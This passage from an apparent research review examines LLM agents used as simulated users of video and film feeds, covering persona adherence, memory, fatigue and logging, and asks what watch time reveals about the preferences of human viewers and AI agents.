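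Even a carefully written persona may include too little about a person's preferences. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested how well people can describe their preferences to an agent, using lotteries rather than feeds. Each of 267 people made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. Afterward, they made 13 new but similar choices, and the researchers checked how many an agent could predict.

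An agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 matched 71% of the new choices when it had the person's written instructions and 74% when it had the person's 13 earlier choices instead. With no information about the person, it matched 65%, so the instructions added only six percentage points. Two earlier choices from the more difficult questions worked as well as the written instructions.

Most of the shortfall seems to come from how people write their preferences down. When Ellis and Huang had Claude describe each person's preferences from the 13 choices, an agent given that description matched 73%, about as well as an agent given the choices themselves. Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, and people's own averaged 239. Text can apparently convey these preferences, but people leave things out. They also had trouble judging their own instructions. Among people for whom one agent did better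 than the other, 56% picked the better one to choose for them, which is not reliably better than chance.

The gaps mattered most for close decisions. Agents with written instructions matched 95% of choices on easy questions, where one lottery was plainly better, but only 66% on hard ones. A feed has easy and hard items too. From "likes cooking clips and dislikes celebrity gossip", an agent can tell what to do with a dumpling recipe, but not with a chef's divorce or an actor's cookbook. Ellis and Huang could compare the agent's answer with what the person later chose. With an assigned persona, there is no real person to compare against, so some clips have no right answer, and a choice the researcher didn't expect doesn't clearly mean the agent failed.

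To find where a persona leaves the choice open, the researcher can show the persona and the clips to several people and ask what the user would do. Clips they disagree on can be left out of the adherence score. The researcher can also add examples of past choices to the persona, as the lottery results suggest. The examples make the preference more precise, but they also give the agent a pattern to copy, so the test measures less whether the agent can apply a stated preference and more whether it can continue a series.

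### Memory

A language model retains nothing between requests, so the software has to include any earlier information in the prompt. SimTok's prompts include the agent's watch history and earlier reactions. Agent4Rec keeps one record of events, such as which films the agent watched and how it rated them, and another of feelings, such as satisfaction and tiredness. After a set number of actions, the software prompts the model to reflect on how satisfied and tired the agent is.

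A/B Agent has a short-term memory for the current session and a long-term memory for earlier ones. The software can search the long-term memory for films with similar descriptions or posters. One agent moved past a page with *The Shawshank Redemption*, despite the film's high rating, because the agent's persona had little interest in drama and its memory held low ratings for films the software had retrieved as similar.

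An agent with memory can get bored. Liu and colleagues give the example of a simulated 30-year-old man who likes deep-sea fishing and mixed martial arts. GPT-4.1 had him watch the first fight video for 30 seconds and like it. Two videos later, it had him skip another fight after 15 seconds, explaining that he wanted variety. A person might do the same, so a test of a recommender should allow it. In a test of the agent, boredom makes the score harder to interpret, because the tenth clip on a topic no longer tests the same thing as the first.

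Memory can also preserve a mistake. If the cooking agent likes a gossip clip by accident, its next prompt will contain a persona that dislikes gossip and a history that suggests the opposite. Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment gave agents both the written instructions and the earlier choices. When the two pointed to different answers, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. If the same holds for feeds, two models with the same persona and the same early mistake could choose increasingly different clips.

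The simplest test has no memory, so every exposure is a fresh trial. The researcher can then add memory and see whether adherence rises or falls over the session.

### Actions and watch time

The list of permitted actions limits what the agent can express. In SimTok, the agent must respond to every video in one of six ways and give a short reason. It can only watch, watch and like, watch and comment, watch and collect (save the video for later), skip, or dislike. Having both "skip" and "dislike" makes a skip less ambiguous.

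Agents in Agent4Rec see a whole page of films at once and compare each film with their tastes before deciding what to watch. This comparison reminds the agent of its persona at every step, which makes the persona easier to follow than in a simulator that only prompts for the next action.

Some simulators add watch time, which can come from very different sources. In *RecoWorld*, the model can choose to watch an item for a set number of seconds, but it only writes "20 seconds" in its reply, and no time passes. Liu and colleagues propose using the total time spent in a session as a reward for training a recommender, so that it learns to keep simulated users from leaving. A recommender trained this way would learn whatever makes the model write larger numbers. The paper reports no experimental results, so it doesn't show whether those numbers reflect the model's interests.

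*LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calculates watch time with a formula. The software first checks whether the opening of a video is strong enough to stop the user from swiping away. It then compares a list of 50 numbers representing the user's interests with numbers representing the video, converts the match into an expected completion ratio (the share of the video that the user watches) and adds random variation. The formula suits a simulation of an entire platform, where asking a language model about every video would be expensive. But the watch times it produces depend on the programmers' assumptions and don't measure how well a language model adheres to stated preferences. Watch times from the formula and from a language model could fill the same column in a log, so the log has to include which method produced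 each number.

### When the agent leaves

Agents in SimTok cannot leave the feed, and each receives five videos per round. In Agent4Rec, agents report their satisfaction and tiredness after each page and decide whether to continue. Their decisions to leave were a poor guide to their satisfaction, since they left after an average of 2.99 pages of random films and 3.02 pages from the recommender they rated highest.

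A/B Agent uses a budget. Each action adds to the agent's fatigue, and the session ends when the total reaches a limit, which is 30 points in the examples that Zhang, Li and colleagues give. The cost of an action is

F = C × [φ_max − (ι − ι_min)(φ_max − φ_min) / (ι_max − ι_min)],

where C is the basic cost of that type of action, ι is the agent's interest in the current page, ι_min and ι_max are the lowest and highest possible interest, and φ_min and φ_max are the smallest and largest multipliers. At the highest interest, the fraction equals φ_max − φ_min, so the cost is C × φ_min. At the lowest interest, the fraction is zero and the cost is C × φ_max. The same action is therefore more tiring on a dull page.

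In the published examples, moving to the next page adds 2 fatigue points and watching and rating a film adds 10, so an agent could watch only three films before its session ended. The agent sees its fatigue when it chooses an action, and as the total rises it becomes more likely to pick less tiring actions or leave. An agent with a cooking persona and 25 points might scroll past a cooking clip because it is close to the limit. This would look like a failure to follow its persona in the log unless the log also recorded fatigue.

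Leaving also affects which exposures are logged. Suppose one agent strongly dislikes gossip and leaves after two gossip clips, while another tolerates it and stays for 50. An average over all exposures then mostly reflects the second agent, which follows its persona less closely. For an agent test, showing every agent the same number of clips is safer. The agent can still have a "leave" button, and the software can record each press without ending the session.

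### The recommender

The recommender can simply pick films at random or, as in one version of Agent4Rec, from the 600 most popular. Agent4Rec also uses three learning algorithms. The oldest, matrix factorisation, gives each user and each film a list of numbers and adjusts them until multiplying a user's numbers by a film's predicts which films the user watches. The recommenders did not learn while the agents browsed, but in a separate experiment Zhang and colleagues retrained them after a full run, adding films from the run to the training data. Adding the films the agents had chosen to watch improved recommendations slightly, but adding the films they had ignored usually made the agents' experience worse.

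SimTok uses matrix factorisation too, but retrains it between rounds, so the agents' reactions change what they see next. By default, half the videos in the first round match an agent's stated interests. Sukiennik and colleagues then give each type of reaction a weight. In simplified form, the recommender adjusts its numbers to reduce

L = (1/N) × Σ wᵢ × errorᵢ,

where N is the number of reactions, errorᵢ measures how badly the recommender predicted reaction i, and wᵢ is the weight of that reaction.

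| Reaction | Default weight | Progressive weight |
|---|---|---|
| Watch only | 1 | 1 |
| Watch and like | 2 | 2 |
| Watch and comment | 2 | 3 |
| Watch and collect | 2 | 4 |
| Skip | 0 | −1 |
| Dislike | −1 | −2 |

With the default weights, a skip is multiplied by zero, so it has no effect on the recommender. If a cooking agent skipped every gossip clip, those skips would not reduce the gossip in its feed, but pressing "dislike" could. With the progressive weights, skipping also counts against a video. Two agents that follow their stated preferences equally well could therefore end up with different feeds because they express dislike differently. The choice of weights also affected how varied the feeds remained, which was the main subject of the SimTok study.

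Zhang, Lin and colleagues built a digital twin in which researchers can replace the recommender without changing the other components. For example, they can swap a TikTok-style recommender for one in the style of the Chinese platform Kuaishou, which gives more weight to social connections. An agent test could likewise start with a fixed list of clips, then replace it with a recommender that learns. If the agent's treatment of gossip changes, the recommender is the likely cause.

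### How the designers checked realism

Zhang and colleagues made the most direct comparison with people. They tested whether agents could pick out films that their human counterparts had watched, and compared the overall distribution of ratings. Four stars was the most common rating for both agents and people, but the agents gave too few low ratings. The agents also tended to pick a similar number of films regardless of how many of those on offer the person had watched. When the person had watched only a tenth of them, just 21% of an agent's picks were correct.

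The evidence that SimTok is realistic is weaker. Sukiennik and colleagues point out that its feeds narrowed over time, as people suspect real feeds do, and that the agents gave sensible reasons for their actions. They did not compare the agents' actions with those of real users. A language model can give a sensible reason for almost any action, so the explanations are weak evidence that a person would have acted the same way.

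For A/B Agent, Zhang, Li and colleagues tested whether their agents would rank recommenders in the same order as a benchmark they call "real-world" performance. The benchmark uses historical data rather than a live trial, and measures how well each recommender's top 20 items matched items that real users went on to choose. The two rankings were largely the same. Agents based on GPT-4o clicked on 23% of random films, 31% of popular ones and 45% of those recommended by DeepFM, which also found the most held-out films.

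Click rates depended heavily on the underlying model. On random films, the rate was 9% for GPT-4o-mini, 23% for GPT-4o and 29% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although all three ranked the recommenders in the same order. The order is enough for choosing between recommenders, but an agent test depends on the rates themselves. If an agent with a cooking persona likes 9% of gossip clips, it may be following its persona or may click on very little of anything. To tell which, the researcher needs to know how often the same model clicks without a persona.

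### One record in the log

Zhang, Lin and colleagues use a log that the software can add to but never edit, so a researcher can replay events in order. They also repeat each experiment with three random seeds, the starting numbers that determine the software's random draws. Their software saves money by storing the language model's answers and reusing them when the same request comes up again. In an agent test, a reused answer does not count as a new observation, because the model has not made the choice again.

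The following invented record describes one exposure for the cooking agent, with the fields that a later analysis would need.

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Run and random seed | Run 12, seed 4081 | Lets others repeat the run |
| Model | Name, exact version and settings | Separates changes in the model from changes in the test |
| Persona | Version 3: likes cooking clips, dislikes celebrity gossip | Defines what counts as adherence |
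| Step and position | Exposure 37, the only clip on screen | Reveals effects of order and placement |
| Clip | No. 2210, "Why their marriage really ended", 42 seconds | Identifies the item and its length |
| Topic label | Celebrity gossip; two people agreed before the run | Allows scoring without the tested model's help |
| Content in the prompt | Title, caption and three frames, no category label | Shows what the agent had to go on |
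| Memory in the prompt | Full text of the last ten exposures and actions | Shows whether earlier events could explain the action |
| Recommender | Version 2, last retrained after exposure 30 | Links the clip to the agent's earlier actions |
| Clips available | List of 100 clip numbers | Shows what the agent could have seen instead |
| Probability of showing this clip | 0.04 | Allows correction for what the recommender favoured |
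| Permitted actions | Like, comment, watch, skip, dislike, leave | Shows what the agent could have done |
| Action | Skip | The behaviour under test |
| Watch time and its source | 3 seconds, written by the model | Keeps written seconds apart from calculated ones |
| Computing time | 1.8 seconds | Prevents confusion with watch time |
| Full reply | Saved text, including any reason | Lets others check how the software read the action |
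| Fatigue and interventions | No fatigue limit, no nudges, no retries | Identifies actions that the software encouraged |
| Comprehension check | In a separate request, the model called the clip celebrity news | Separates misreading from ignoring the persona |

The probability is easy to forget and often impossible to recover later. A recommender that learns will favour some clips, so the log over-represents them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues mention a standard correction, inverse propensity weighting, which gives less weight to items that the recommender was especially likely to show. Suppose a researcher wants to know how the agent would have done on a different feed. Let pₜ be the probability that the recommender showed the clip at step t, qₜ the probability that the other feed would have shown it, and Yₜ equal 1 if the action fitted the persona and 0 if it did not. Over T exposures, the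 estimated adherence on the other feed is

(1/T) × Σ (qₜ / pₜ) × Yₜ.

In the example record, the recommender had a 4% chance of showing the clip about the marriage. A feed that chose evenly among the 100 available clips would have had a 1% chance of showing it, so this exposure gets a weight of 0.01 / 0.04, or 0.25. A clip that the recommender had a 0.5% chance of showing would get a weight of 2. This formula works for an agent without memory. If the agent remembers earlier clips, a different feed would have given it different memories, so each weight has to account for the whole sequence of clips up to that exposure.

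The correction also fails if the recommender had no chance of showing some of the clips. A/B Agent takes its pages from a list of 20 items, so an item the recommender ranks 21st never appears, and weighting can't be used to estimate what the agent would have done with it. A researcher can avoid this by having the software pick a clip at random from the whole catalogue for, say, one exposure in ten, and including those random picks when calculating each clip's probability of being shown.

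## What watch time shows about human viewers

The watch-time measure in simulated feeds comes from video platforms, which use the seconds a person spends on a video to estimate how much that person likes it. A platform can record watch time for every video it shows, whereas viewers press "like" on only a few. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) points out that clicks are little help in a feed where each video starts by itself. Zhan, Pei and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*, describe attention as a scarce resource that companies compete for. A person can like posts on several apps, but a minute spent on one app can't be spent on another. Watch time also doesn't depend on the viewer's memory or honesty, because the viewer doesn't have to report it.

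Viewers' behaviour carries some information about their satisfaction. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a short-video service that asked viewers "Are you satisfied with this video?" The answers correlated strongly with the same viewers' behaviour, which included likes and time spent. The researchers still trained their recommender on the answers because they found it difficult to define an absolute level of satisfaction from behaviour alone.

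Treating watch time as evidence of preference means assuming that it varies with interest and not with something else, and that people spend their time on what they want. Research on human viewers gives reasons to doubt both assumptions.

### Seconds and ratios

Suppose a viewer watches 18 seconds of a 20-second cooking clip and 24 seconds of a 60-second gossip clip. Both clips are of ordinary length. In the viewing histories that 100 TikTok users donated for *SILC* (2026), the median video lasted 23 seconds and a quarter lasted about a minute or more.

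The viewer watched 24 seconds of a 60-second gossip clip and 18 seconds of a 20-second cooking clip. Gossip ranks first by seconds watched, but cooking ranks first by completion ratio, with 0.90 against 0.40. The ranking by seconds looks like a result of duration bias, which arises because a longer video can collect more watch time regardless of the viewer's interest.

Zhan and colleagues analysed more than 20 billion viewings on Kuaishou and found that typical watch time rose with the length of the video. They also found that the app had shifted towards showing longer videos over 11 months, because its recommender was designed to increase watch time.

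Length therefore affects the log by changing both how long people watch a video and which videos they see. Zhan and colleagues call length a confounder for this reason. They consider the effect on viewing natural, and think a good prediction should include it, but they treat the effect on which videos the app shows as a bias to remove. Fixing the sequence of clips in advance removes this bias, but length still affects watch time.

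Dividing watch time by clip length overcorrects, favouring short clips because they are easier to finish. If a viewer watches two minutes of a five-minute cooking lesson and lets a six-second gossip clip run to the end, the lesson has a ratio of 0.40 and the gossip clip has a ratio of 1.0, although the viewer spent 20 times as long on the lesson.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time*, found evidence of this fault in data from Kuaishou and WeChat's video service. They looked only at viewings in which people had watched the whole video, all of which have the highest ratio. People had liked or forwarded the longer videos more often, so finishing a short video was weaker evidence of interest than finishing a long one.

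### Comparing clips of similar length

Zhan and colleagues' solution is to compare each viewing only with viewings of videos about as long. They sort the data by video length and split it into equal groups. Within each group *k*, they replace the seconds *w* with a rank:

Φₖ(*w*) = the share of viewings in group *k* that lasted *w* seconds or less.

Whether this correction ranks cooking or gossip first depends on how long other people watch clips of similar length. Suppose 18 seconds on the cooking clip is longer than 60% of viewings of clips around 20 seconds long. If most people abandon one-minute clips early, 24 seconds on the gossip clip might be longer than 75% of viewings of one-minute clips, and gossip ranks first. If people tend to stay with one-minute clips, 24 seconds might be longer than only 45%, and cooking ranks first. A researcher with data from only one viewer and these two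 clips can't apply the correction.

Having too few groups mixes short and long videos together, while having too many leaves each group with too little data for reliable ranks. In a test on about 1.3 billion viewings, Zhan and colleagues got their best predictions with 20 to 30 groups. They then tried the method on the live Kuaishou app for 24 hours, with 5% of users (more than 15 million people) in each arm. Total watch time rose by 0.746% compared with a recommender that predicted seconds directly, a large gain by industry standards. Likes, follows, shares and comments did not change significantly, so there was no sign that people liked the videos more.

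Some people also watch everything for longer than others do. *Fleeting Attention While Scrolling* recorded over 42,000 image views in more than 1,000 browsing sessions on an imitation of Instagram. Most posts got less than a second. Dwell time, the equivalent of watch time for still posts, varied mainly because of differences between people, not because of the content, the context or the likes on display. It also fell as a session went on, so a cooking post near the end would tend to get less time than the same post at the start.

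In data like these, differences between two people's watch times mostly reflect their habits. Newer corrections account for this. The recommender in the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) ranks each viewing against the same person's past viewings of videos of similar length. *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation* (2025), by Liu, Han and colleagues at TikTok's parent company ByteDance, compares watch time with what is usual for similar users and similar items, because popularity also distorts it.

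### How long the viewer would have stayed

Ranking has a weakness with finished videos. Two people who watch a 30-second clip to the end get the same score, even if one of them would happily have watched ten minutes more. Zhao and colleagues try to recover this difference with what they call counterfactual watch time, the time a person would spend on a video if it were long enough. If *w*ᶜ is that time and *d* is the length of the video, the log shows

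*w* = min(*w*ᶜ, *d*).

Counterfactual time is how long a viewer would have watched if the video were long enough. The log shows this time if the viewer leaves early, but if they finish, it shows only that the time was at least the video's length, *d*. Zhao and colleagues prove that no formula applied to observed watch time alone can recover interest, because viewers with different levels of interest can all finish the same video. Their method uses a model to estimate the missing time from what it has learned about the user and the video.

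To turn time into interest, they treat watching as a purchase. The viewer's total enjoyment after *w* seconds is *ω* log(*w* + 1), so each second adds less than the one before. The cost is *c* per second, for the viewer's time and effort. A rational viewer stops when one more second is worth exactly what it costs:

*ω* / (*w*ᶜ + 1) = *c*, which gives *w*ᶜ = *ω*/*c* − 1.

Here *ω* is the initial appeal of the video. Zhao and colleagues set it to 1/(−log *r*), where *r* is interest on a scale from 0 to 1, and this gives

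*r* = exp(−1 / (*c*(*w*ᶜ + 1))).

The viewer in the example left both clips before the end, so the counterfactual times are the same as the observed ones, 18 and 24 seconds. With *c* at 0.05, interest is 0.35 for cooking and 0.45 for gossip, so gossip still ranks first, as it did by plain seconds. If the viewer had stayed two seconds longer and finished the cooking clip, the formula would give only a minimum for cooking, and the model would have to estimate the rest.

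A careful correction for duration bias can agree with the measure it was meant to replace. The two main corrections differ in how they interpret an unfinished clip. If someone watches 24 seconds of a one-minute clip, Zhan and colleagues compare that with how long other people watch one-minute clips, while Zhao and colleagues count it as 24 seconds of the person's time, whatever the clip's length.

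People replay short videos more often than long ones, which suggests they wanted more and gives some support to the idea behind counterfactual watch time. But *Multi-Granularity Distribution Modeling for Video Watch Time Prediction via Exponential-Gaussian Mixture Network* (2025) argues that the method ignores those replays because it caps watch time at the length of the video. The assumption that enjoyment falls steadily is also doubtful for a recipe video, where the finished dish comes last.

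The main test of the method was partly circular because it defined interest by watch time. The data contained no direct measure of interest, so Zhao and colleagues counted people as interested if they had finished a short video or watched a longer one past a threshold. On the WeChat data, with one type of recommender, their method scored 0.703 at identifying these cases, compared with 0.651 for the completion ratio and 0.5 for guessing. That is a clear gain in predicting long viewings, but the pattern of likes on finished videos is better evidence about interest because likes are separate from watch time.

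### What predicts a finished video

If watch time mainly reflected taste, information about the viewer should help a lot in predicting it. Coimbra Vieira, Mousavi and colleagues (2026) tested this in a controlled experiment on TikTok, reported in *Exploring the limits of predicting user watching behavior with short-form videos*. Participants watched a playlist the researchers had compiled, so the app's personalisation could not affect what they saw. The researchers then tried to predict whether a person would watch a video to the end, and repeated the analysis on data from ordinary use.

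Simple facts about the video, especially its length, were the strongest predictors in both settings. Adding viewers' demographic information improved the predictions only slightly. Earlier research found that people rarely finish more than 60% of the videos in their feeds, and that this share stays roughly constant over time, even as the app learns their tastes.

The experiment doesn't show that interest is irrelevant, because age and gender are poor proxies for taste. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) reports 70% accuracy in predicting, from a video's content, whether a TikTok user would watch more than a tenth of it. It also found that people spend much of each day's viewing on a few topics, but those topics change frequently. Someone who truthfully says they like cooking may therefore watch very few cooking videos in a particular week.

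Watch time also depends on what else is on the page. *WatchLens* (2026) describes an experiment in which one group of viewers saw suggestions from the same category as the current video, while another saw suggestions drawn evenly from five categories. The list of suggestions seems to have affected both how long people watched a single video and whether they went on to another. To watch a clip, a viewer gives up whatever else they could be watching, so the same 18 seconds can mean different things on different feeds.

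### Attention without approval

People look at things they don't like, even when length, habits and alternatives are held constant. In *Quantifying attention via dwell time and engagement in a social media browsing environment* (2022), Lin, Pennycook and colleagues showed 628 Americans a feed of 120 posts, mostly news headlines, and measured how long each post stayed on screen (its dwell time). Participants could also mark posts they would "like" or share. Pressing a button adds to dwell time, so the researchers estimated how long each person took to do this and subtracted it. A separate group rated the posts on qualities such as truth, familiarity and provocation, and the researchers combined these ratings into a credibility score and a sensationalism score.

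People spent longer on more sensational posts but were less likely to engage with them. The pattern was reversed for more credible posts. The effects on time were small. People spent about 4% longer on a post one standard deviation more sensational than average, while the odds that they would like or share it were about 20% lower. Still, they spent roughly a third longer on posts they engaged with than on posts they didn't, even after adjustment for button presses. Long dwell times therefore partly reflect approval and partly the pull of a surprising headline.

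On TikTok, following an account is a fairly direct statement of preference. *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023) reports that people were less likely to finish videos from accounts they followed than other videos, but more likely to press "like" on them. A researcher who measured preference only by finished videos would conclude that these users preferred videos from accounts they didn't follow. One explanation for the difference in finished videos is that the videos from other accounts were more popular with everyone.

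Barrie, Atalay and ElKattan (2026), in *Information Diets Are More Diverse in Attention Than in Engagement*, separated attention from approval using clicks instead of viewing time. They built a copy of a social media site and ran four studies on it, one in the United Kingdom and three in the United States. Each participant had two minutes to browse a feed of 100 or 120 political posts, balanced between left and right and shown in random order. The site cut off every post after about 100 characters. A click on "Read more" counted as attention, and a like or share counted as engagement. Afterwards, participants placed themselves on a political scale from left to right.

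People's politics only weakly predicted which posts they opened. Pooled across the studies, a participant one standard deviation further to the right had about 8% higher odds of opening a right-leaning post relative to a left-leaning one. The same difference in politics nearly doubled the odds for likes and shares, and roughly tripled them in the American sample matched to the population.

Participants may have opened posts without realising which side they came from. People favour their own side in experiments where they choose between news articles with clearer political labels, and Barrie and colleagues accept that clearer labels could narrow the gap they found. Their measure also can't be compared directly with watch time, since someone can look at the first 100 characters of a post for a minute without opening it. But if a declared taste works like a declared political position, a viewer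 who dislikes gossip might open nearly as many gossip posts as anyone else but not like them.

### Viewers who want two things

This evidence may mean that attention and approval measure different things and neither is wrong, or that people act against their own wishes. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) looked for such conflicts among Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and interact with them as they normally would. They then saw eight different posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them according to how much they wanted similar content in their ideal feed.

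Participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources than to low-quality ones, but didn't interact with them any more. The mock feed recorded interactions, not watch time, so the study is evidence about the gap between words and behaviour in general. It can't show how common the gap is, because the final sample had 20 people and the researchers excluded anyone who showed no gap, since they wanted to interview people about it. One participant recalled that liking a single conspiracy post had brought many similar posts that they did not want.

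Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users that points to the same conflict on a real platform. The Stanford-led team surveyed the users about 19 personal values, such as humility and hedonism, then compared their answers with the posts in two of their feeds, one showing accounts they followed and the other selected by X's algorithm. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them. The researchers attribute this to people engaging more with posts they disagree with, which X treats as a sign of interest. X's measure of engagement combines reading time with replies, reposts and follows, so the result can't be attributed to reading time alone, and angry replies may matter more.

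Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan modelled this conflict in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) by giving the viewer two decision-makers. They use psychologists' names for fast, impulsive thinking (System 1) and slow, reflective thinking (System 2). Zhao and colleagues instead assume a rational viewer who stops when the next second is no longer worth it. In the two-system model, each item has a separate value for each system, and the platform observes the viewer's behaviour but not these values. If an item appeals to System 1, the viewer carries on to the next without deliberating. Otherwise, System 2 decides whether the feed is worth more than whatever else the viewer could be doing.

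A simplified version of the model shows that long sessions can be worth very little to the viewer. Suppose System 2 would rather stop at once, and each clip independently has a probability *p* of appealing to System 1. The viewer leaves at the first clip that doesn't, so the session lasts an average of 1/(1 − *p*) clips. A feed with a *p* of 0.5 averages two clips per session and one with a *p* of 0.9 averages ten, although System 2 would have preferred to watch neither.

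In the full model, System 2 can also foresee that the viewer will get stuck and refuse to open the app. Viewing may then climb steadily as a feed becomes more tempting, until the viewer suddenly quits. But watch time and satisfaction can rise together if the platform adds clips that System 2 values. Total watch time therefore doesn't show whether viewers stayed because the feed was tempting or because they valued the clips.

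One objection to treating System 2's wishes as what the viewer really wants, as the model does, is that stated preferences can be idealised. People asked about their ideal feed may describe the person they would like to be, or give the answer that makes them look good. They can give coins to a science journal without having to read it afterwards, and a person who enjoys gossip every evening but gives it no coins may be embarrassed by it. Kim and colleagues were aware of this problem, known as social desirability bias, so in the interviews they asked participants to design a feed for a fictional person instead of judging their own. This removed some of the embarrassment, but it also meant participants were no longer stating their own preferences.

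Stated preferences can also be measured in money. Solheim and Wang (2026), in *Algorithms and Parasitic Content on Social Media*, registered an experiment with at least 1,000 female social media users aged 18 to 26. Participants first state how much they would pay to keep certain kinds of video, such as weight-loss content, out of a feed. The researchers carry out a small fraction of these choices, so an insincere answer can have real consequences. Participants then have up to ten minutes to watch, skip or replay videos in a stream of 40 from TikTok. The researchers compare the watch time for each kind of video with the amount participants said they would pay to avoid it.

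The registry entry lists no results yet. If participants who would pay to avoid weight-loss videos still watch them to the end, it will be harder to dismiss their stated preferences as idealised. If they skip those videos quickly, that will be evidence that watch time reflects preferences, which most of the other studies did not test.

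## What watch time shows about an AI agent

A person who watches a clip uses time they could have spent on something else. A language model faces no comparable tradeoff, because it receives the clip's caption, transcript or frames all at once, spends no time watching the clip afterwards, and has no other app available.

Logs of AI agents often include watch times, and the figures can come from three different sources. Suppose the cooking agent reaches a 42-second clip about an actor's divorce. The model takes 3.4 seconds to reply to the request, which is its computing time. Its reply includes "watch for 2 seconds", a number the model produces as part of its answer, called a written duration. The agent then leaves the feed after ten pages. The number of pages or clips it goes through before leaving is its browsing depth. Browsing depth is a count, but developers of simulated users often treat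 it as a measure of how long the user stays.

### Computing time

Computing time depends heavily on equipment. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, gives the example of a model writing 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 seconds through an online service with network delays, or 20 seconds on a consumer graphics card. Some providers also offer the same model at different speeds. An agent could therefore take five times as long to make the same choice about the same clip.

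Longer replies also take longer to generate, so computing time might reflect how much the model writes about a clip. Researchers can measure that directly by counting tokens, which removes the effect of the equipment. But a long reply doesn't necessarily mean interest. The cooking agent might accept a dumpling recipe in one sentence but need a paragraph to decide what to do with a clip about a chef's divorce.

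In a simulated feed, the model's computing time does little harm, because the software can leave it out of the watch time it sends to the recommender. A real platform counts that time as watch time. The advertising group WPP describes this problem in *Social Agents Pod*, an account of its SocialAgents system. According to the account, the software shows posts from a live platform one at a time to a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The model receives a persona and the post's image or video frames, caption and other details. It returns a probability for each possible action, a reason, a description of the post and how long to stay on it.

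The software then adjusts the probabilities to match typical engagement rates on the platform and draws one action at random, as Stavrou and Gkikizas explain in *The adventures of AI agents on social media*. Because an unlikely action will sometimes come up, a single like in the log is weak evidence about the persona, and the probabilities are a better record of the model's judgment.

Each request to the model took 3.4 seconds on average. The agent stayed on the post while it waited, and the platform logged the wait as watch time. WPP acknowledges that this exaggerates the agent's engagement. It expects the delay to be roughly the same for every post, so that comparisons between posts and between personas remain meaningful.

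Whether that is right depends on the comparison. Suppose the model intends to stay for 1 second on a gossip post and 15 seconds on a cooking post. The table shows what the platform would log if every post had the average delay, and what it would log if only posts the agent stays on had a delay, a change WPP plans to make.

| | Gossip post | Cooking post | Difference | Ratio | Posts over 3 seconds |
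|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended stay | 1 s | 15 s | 14 s | 15 | One |
| Delay on every post | 4.4 s | 18.4 s | 14 s | 4.2 | Both |
| Delay only on posts the agent stays on | 1 s | 18.4 s | 17.4 s | 18.4 | One |

A uniform delay preserves the order of the posts and the difference in seconds, but it reduces the cooking post's watch time from 15 times the gossip post's to about four times. If the platform counts anything over 3 seconds as a view, it will count every skip as one.

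If the platform uses completion ratios, the delay can even change the order of the clips. Suppose the gossip clip is 5 seconds long and the cooking clip is 30. The intended ratios are 0.20 for gossip and 0.50 for cooking. The delay raises them to 0.88 and 0.61, so the clip the agent meant to skip looks more interesting.

The delay also makes some personas impossible to act out. One of Stavrou and Gkikizas's two personas, a financial analyst called George, skips memes in under two seconds. The software's delay averages 3.4 seconds, so it usually can't move on that fast. Stavrou and Gkikizas cite an average attention span of 1.7 seconds for videos on mobile phones, and note that the time a model takes to respond wrongly registers as interest in every post it considers. They also report that the interests of both personas broadened over several sessions, and these false signals may have contributed.

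The delay may also vary between posts. WPP's software rejects replies in the wrong format and requests new ones, waits longer after repeated failures, and can switch to a different model. Random failures only add noise. But if videos or long captions cause more failures, the platform will log extra viewing time for those posts, and the agent will seem to like them more.

The software could subtract the computing time from the intended stay. For the cooking post, it would wait 3.4 seconds for the reply and another 11.6 seconds before moving on, for the intended total of 15. This doesn't help with the gossip post, because the intended 1-second stay is over before the reply arrives.

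WPP's planned change would use a small, fast model to decide whether to scroll past a post, and send the post to the language model only if the agent stays. This would make quick skips possible, but the small model would then make many of the decisions needed to test whether the language model acts on an assigned preference. If the cooking agent skipped every gossip clip, those skips might be the small model's decisions rather than the language model's.

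### Written durations

A model can write down a watch time that no clock has measured. SocialAgents uses the model's figure to decide how long to stay on a post, but the model writes that figure before the stay begins.

Models are also bad at estimating how long their own work takes. Garikaparthi asked four models to estimate how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, then timed them. GPT-5's typical estimate was 6.1 times too long and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times too long. Both did somewhat better at telling long tasks from short ones, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.35 between estimated and actual times. Two smaller open models tended to underestimate, and their estimates did not correlate significantly with the actual times.

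GPT-4o misjudged how long tasks had taken even when asked afterwards. It estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken about 8 seconds, and on longer tasks with tools, it estimated 30 seconds for work that had taken ten minutes. If a researcher asks an agent how long it spent on a clip, the answer is therefore likely to be a guess based on how long such a thing usually takes.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) were more positive in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*. They found that models have some awareness of passing time and can use the number of tokens in a conversation to judge how long it lasted. The models also gave shorter answers when users were in a hurry. Their ability varied with their size and reasoning skills. By contrast, *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) reports that agents often fail to take passing time into account when deciding whether to use a tool. Both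 findings can be true, because the amount of text is a rough clue to the length of a conversation but not to the speed of a particular computer.

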